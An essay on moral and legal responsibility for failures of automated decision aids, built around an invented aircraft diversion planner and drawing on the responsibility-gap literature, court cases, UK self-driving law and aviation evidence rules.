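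The rule is useful because everyone knows before take-off who decides in an emergency. It fits the invented flight fairly well, since the pilot had more than six minutes to open the weather page. But he would still have been in command if no page in the cockpit could display the newer report, W2, even though he could not have known about the error. He would also have been in command if the planner had turned towards airport B by itself and given him ten seconds to object, though he could hardly have stopped it.

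Being "responsible" can mean having the job of deciding, having to explain what happened, deserving blame or having to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, which mainly concerns who must compensate for harm. For example, the Montreal Convention of 1999 requires an airline to compensate passengers injured in an accident on an international flight, up to a limit, even if it did nothing wrong. On the two altered flights, the pilot should still explain what he saw and did, but he would not deserve blame for the planner's mistake. It is harder to determine who should explain that mistake and whether anyone deserves blame for it.

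### Many hands, and a computer to blame

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits the four barriers to accountability she described. Many people build each system, which makes it hard to tell who caused a failure. Developers treat bugs as inevitable. People blame the computer. Software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

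The argument from "many hands" depends on the premise that blame belongs to someone whose faulty action caused the harm. In a complex system, the people whose actions led most directly to the harm may not have made the important decisions. On the invented flight, everyone involved could blame someone else. Two teams of engineers shaped how the planner used its weather snapshot, testers ran the cases on their list, the airline bought an approved product, and the regulator relied on the tests.

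That makes the responsible people hard to find, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible. The change records would lead an investigator to the team that added diversion planning without testing how it handled a late weather report. Each person's responsibility doesn't have to shrink when more people share it. If two engineers each had a duty to run that test and neither did, each failed completely in that duty.

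Machine learning makes it easier for developers to excuse errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. Its developers can attribute any wrong diagnosis to the expected 6 percent, and if accuracy falls in service, they can call that a bug. A planner's manufacturer could similarly argue that one bad proposal in 1,000 was within the approved rate. The airline should then check whether the bad proposals have a common cause. If most of them involve old weather reports, the manufacturer has a fault to repair, whatever the overall rate.

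Nissenbaum argues that people who blame the computer tend to look no further because they already have one explanation. She compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet played a part but intended nothing. Readers who think some future programs might have intentions can still accept her practical warning. An inquiry that stops at "the planner got it wrong" will miss the untested snapshot.

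### When nobody could foresee the behaviour

Many hands leave an investigator with too many candidates. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines may leave none. His argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do.
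3. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

In one of his examples, an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the elevator will eventually minimize overall waiting times, but it could not have predicted this wait.

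The second step applies only partly to aviation, because EASA does not intend to allow certified systems to learn during operations. But a network that stopped learning before it entered service can still have acquired an unnoticed tendency in training, such as avoiding small airports.

The first step is more doubtful, because it leaves open how much a person has to foresee. A manufacturer cannot predict which flights will get a bad proposal, but it knows that some will. It can test the planner further, restrict its use or decide not to sell it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. He treats this as a different point, but it is probably the more important one for an airline deciding whether to keep the planner in service.

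Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender, and considers whom a court should try.

- The programmers may have warned of the machine's limits, and an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk, like an officer who orders artillery fire, but blaming the officer becomes less fair as the machine chooses more of its own targets.
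- The machine is not a candidate because punishment requires suffering, and nobody can make it suffer in a way that people would take seriously.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who act on their own but are not fully responsible for what they do, and whose commanders do not fully control them.

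A version of the problem arises even when a human makes the final decision. Sparrow describes research on a cockpit system that interprets sensor data and shows a fighter pilot which objects are probably friendly and which are hostile. This system is effectively an electronic crew member. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the system labels a friendly aircraft as hostile and the pilot fires on it.

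His argument relies heavily on the idea that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. In a note, he admits that this is an oversimplification, because other people may be responsible for the circumstances in which the agent acts. This is a large concession, since a manufacturer that released a planner without testing it on late reports, or an airline that told pilots not to question it, would have helped create those circumstances.

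### Can existing practices fill the gap?

Zac Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, in The Gradient, summarises Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's reply to Sparrow, which treats autonomous weapons as engineered products. They argue that armies may use such weapons if they endanger civilians less than all-human armies would and the risk is as low as technology allows. By the same reasoning, nobody is to blame if engineers correctly design a bridge for the worst rain in 500 years and it collapses in the worst rain in 1,000. Cogley objects that a well-trained soldier who commits a war crime is still to blame, so good preparation can't settle every moral question about an agent that makes real choices. The objection has little force against a diversion planner, which is much closer to a bridge than to a soldier. But somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and can be asked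 to defend that decision.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also concludes that autonomous AI causes no gap. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) distinguishes three senses of responsibility (answerability, attributability and accountability) and argues that AI systems undermine none of them.

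These replies persuasively counter the claim that nobody could be responsible, but they are less helpful to an investigator, because a practice that can adapt may not have done so yet. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator might all agree that somebody should explain the planner's mistake, yet each refer the investigator to another.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose avoiding this by letting a person of high standing accept responsibility for a machine's actions in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The investigator could then name who is responsible. That person would not be guilty of others' mistakes, and the arrangement would be unfair if they had no power to prevent them. For example, an airline executive who accepts responsibility for the planners on 300 aircraft needs the authority to switch all of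 them off.

John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* and welcomes some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option seriously wrongs somebody, and a person who makes one may carry the burden for life. Leaving such a choice to a machine could spare people that burden. A crew might face one if their aircraft lost its engines over a city. The invented diversion was not a tragic choice, because A was the better airport, and Danaher's argument is no reason to excuse an ordinary mistake.

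People disagree partly because they use one name for several problems. In 2021 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separated these problems in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the gaps have different sources, some technical and others organisational, so a remedy for one may leave the others open. The table applies their four gaps to the flight on which the pilot could not see W2 and lists suggested remedies for that case.

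| Gap | What is missing | On the altered flight | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Each engineer's choice looked reasonable at the time | A clear duty to test late reports, so that skipping the test is a fault |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to those affected | The captain cannot tell passengers why the planner rejected A | Explanations that include the source and age of each figure |
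| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The regulator cannot say why it accepted the tests | Published reasons for each approval |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing the harm as their job | No team looked after the shared weather snapshot | A named owner for every shared component |

A better on-screen explanation would help with the second gap but not the fourth. Punishing an engineer might satisfy people worried about the first gap but leave no one responsible for the snapshot.

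### Blame and the nearest human

When it is unclear who is responsible for an accident, people usually still blame someone. Madeleine Clare Elish argues that they blame the human closest to the machine. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

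She gives a structural reason for this in aviation. Regulators certify the autopilot but not the combination of pilot and autopilot, and they treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the autopilot hands over on time and the aircraft then crashes, the autopilot has met that standard, so only the pilot can have failed. Yet decades of research show that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, and that their skills fade when automation does most of the flying.

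Elish finds the same pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

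Elish's evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and their press coverage, so it cannot show how often operators take undeserved blame. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had spent months on it by the time the story became public. Elish expects a moral crumple zone mainly in the first days after a widely reported accident. Later proceedings can correct early accounts of who was to blame. French courts have since tried the airline and Airbus for manslaughter over Air France 447, one of her main cases.

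The prosecution after the Tempe crash supports her more strongly. The day after Uber's test car killed a pedestrian, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault but did not rule out charges against the car's operator. In March 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash.

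Vasquez was partly to blame, since her job was to watch the road. But the NTSB had also criticised Uber's decisions, such as cutting the crew to one operator. The criminal law dealt with one person's inattention far more easily than with a series of decisions inside a company, so blame can be badly distributed even when the person blamed deserves it.

When no human is at the controls, it is harder to identify the person closest to the failure. After the Cruise accident in San Francisco, the company bore the penalties. Removing the pilot from an aircraft might similarly shift blame towards the manufacturer and the airline, or else onto a remote supervisor watching ten aircraft at once.

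### Can the machine itself be accountable?

Blog of the APA (2023) quotes a warning from a 1979 IBM slide, "A computer can never be held accountable". Whether that is true depends on which part of accountability is meant. A program can give information and answer questions, as MYCIN did when a doctor typed WHY, but it cannot bear consequences because it has no licence, money or reputation of its own to lose.

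A Canadian airline has tried to disclaim responsibility for its chatbot's answers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, it argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

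In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot produced its answer, because Moffatt had a screenshot, the answer was wrong, and the company had given it to a customer. The case is small and other courts don't have to follow it, but it shows that a forum can sometimes assign liability without the explanation an engineer would need to fix the system.

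Some philosophers nevertheless want to sanction machines. *Punishing Robots* presents this as a way out of Sparrow's problem. The nearest equivalents for an electronic crew member would be to withdraw it from service, retrain it, or restrict it, for example to listing airports without recommending one. Authorities can similarly take away a pilot's licence, send the pilot back to the simulator, or withdraw permission to fly certain types of aircraft.

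Cogley argues for such measures. People punish each other to deter, to educate, to express condemnation and to restore trust. He thinks designers could one day build a robot that recognises criticism, represents how serious its mistake was, and changes its behaviour, a process he calls "machine guilt". The robot would not need to feel pain, and he argues that it is better if punishment can achieve its purposes without suffering.

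He cites an experiment that suggests people would accept this. A robot called Robovie wrongly told participants that they had found only five items in a game and had therefore lost. Afterwards, 65 percent held it at least partly accountable, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. Hidden experimenters were controlling Robovie, but 71 percent of the participants believed it was acting by itself. Many had therefore blamed a machine for what people made it do, as Nissenbaum feared.

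Deterrence is the weakest part of the case. Grounding version 4.2 of the planner would not make version 4.3 more careful, though it might make the manufacturer more careful. If the manufacturer charges airlines $2,000 a month for each aircraft, and a regulator withdraws the planner from 200 aircraft for three months, that costs the manufacturer $1.2 million with no loss to the program. The sanction is also hard to distinguish from maintenance if designers can have a robot correct itself as soon as someone tells it about a mistake, without any punishment, as Cogley himself accepts they could.

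Withdrawing, retraining or restricting an electronic crew member is still worthwhile, because it protects later flights. But people can mistake these measures for a decision about who was responsible. If an airline announced that it had retired the faulty planner, the public might stop asking why nobody had tested it. Retraining can also destroy evidence, so the manufacturer should first save a working copy of the version that made the mistake.

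### Naming a company in advance

Britain decides who answers for a self-driving car before anything goes wrong. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself on the road only if the government has authorised it. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company, often the manufacturer, that takes responsibility for how the car drives. The company must be of good repute, have enough money and be competent to do the job.

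The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. That protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and they do not respond despite having enough time. The person still has other duties, such as insuring the car. If the car breaks the rules, the regulator can fine the company or restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime, and managers can also be liable for it.

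*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) explains that if the car's recorder confirms that the automated system was driving, the company is legally liable instead of the user. In this brief summary, "liable" covers more than one thing. The company faces regulatory penalties, while an injured person normally claims from the car's insurer under an earlier Act, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

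This comes close to Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, but adds a company that can change the software and a regulator that can stop it from operating. It answers much of Elish's concern, since the human loses protection only after a fair chance to act. However, the scheme is largely untested, and in 2025 the government was aiming to have it fully in place in the second half of 2027. It also works best when control passes completely between the human and the software. On the invented flight, the pilot decided after the planner made a proposal, so both contributed to the decision and the log would show no switch between them.

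Aviation has nothing similar for electronic crew members yet. The second issue of EASA's Concept Paper ends with eight questions on accountability, adapted from a European checklist for trustworthy AI. They include whether independent parties can audit the system, whether the company has considered an ethics board, and whether suppliers, users and workers can report risks. An applicant can answer all eight without naming who would be accountable for a wrong decision.

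Two of EASA's responses show the limits of a safety agency's role. Asked whether outsiders will oversee the company's ethical concerns and accountability measures, EASA replies that this is outside its remit and belongs to another European or national authority. Asked whether the system will include a form of redress for people it harms, EASA refers to continuous safety assessment and to protective features such as a safety net. These might prevent another bad diversion, but they would not compensate people who had already been harmed.

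The omission matters more as designers plan aircraft in which no pilot makes the decisions. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong imagines an air taxi over a city when a thunderstorm blocks its route, communications worsen and another aircraft enters the same corridor. The onboard AI, a remote operator or air traffic control might have to choose a new route, and Yi argues that the industry has not decided how much authority the AI should have.

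Yi proposes five conditions for giving a machine such authority. Someone must have permitted it to make that kind of decision, there must be evidence that it performs well, and others must be able to reconstruct its decisions. The permission must be reviewed when conditions or software change, and a person or organisation must be able to explain, correct and respond. Regulators would sort decisions into those the machine may make, those a human must confirm, and emergency decisions that people review afterwards.

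Yi also warns that a person can be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. These three conditions are a good test for any rule that names a human. The pilot on the invented flight had the time and the means, but nothing prompted them to look for the newer report. A rule that named a remote supervisor with ten aircraft and ten seconds to respond would fail on time alone. Yi wants accountability to follow the whole chain, from the designer to the supervisor, which is fair but risks bringing back the problem of many hands. The British approach could help, because one company would have to answer first and could then pursue its suppliers.

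### When courts want the same recordings

Whoever has to answer, most of the evidence will come from recordings that safety investigators also need. Pilots and engineers speak more openly to investigators if their words will not be used in a prosecution. But courts must decide who did wrong or who must pay, and a judge who cannot see the best evidence may decide unjustly.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for accident investigation, requires a designated authority to weigh the benefit of letting courts use cockpit recordings and witness statements against the harm to the present investigation and future ones. Countries differ in what they let courts use. American law bars the NTSB's report on an accident's probable cause from civil lawsuits for damages, but allows the facts its investigators collected. England's Court of Appeal ruled in 2014 that a judge could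 consider an official accident report in a claim over a fatal crash.

A court can release some of the evidence that accident investigators hold and protect the rest. In August 2015 a jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham, on England's south coast, and killed 11 people. Police asked the High Court for the investigators' evidence. In 2016 the court released film from cameras in the cockpit but refused to release what the pilot had told investigators, because disclosing it might make future pilots stay silent. Prosecutors charged the pilot with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

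The same division would work for much of an electronic crew member's log. The pilot's interview needs protection because he might otherwise be less candid, whereas a planner logs the same entries even if a court may read them. But the log also records what the pilot did, including that he never opened the weather page.

Keeping the whole log secret could hurt the pilot whom secrecy was meant to protect. From the flight data and voice recordings alone, a court would see that the pilot took 40 seconds to accept the wrong airport. The log would also show that the screen did not show the time of the weather report. Pilots' unions have good reasons to fear the misuse of recordings, but in a case like this the pilot's own lawyer would want the log in court.

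The manufacturer has the opposite interest. Claimants can use any internal step it records as evidence against it, so if it may choose what to log, it has a reason to leave out weather reports the program did not use. Promising to keep the log out of court would reduce that temptation, but it would also deprive people of evidence they need. If the regulator instead specifies the entries, including information the program had on board but did not use, the manufacturer cannot lower its liability by recording less.
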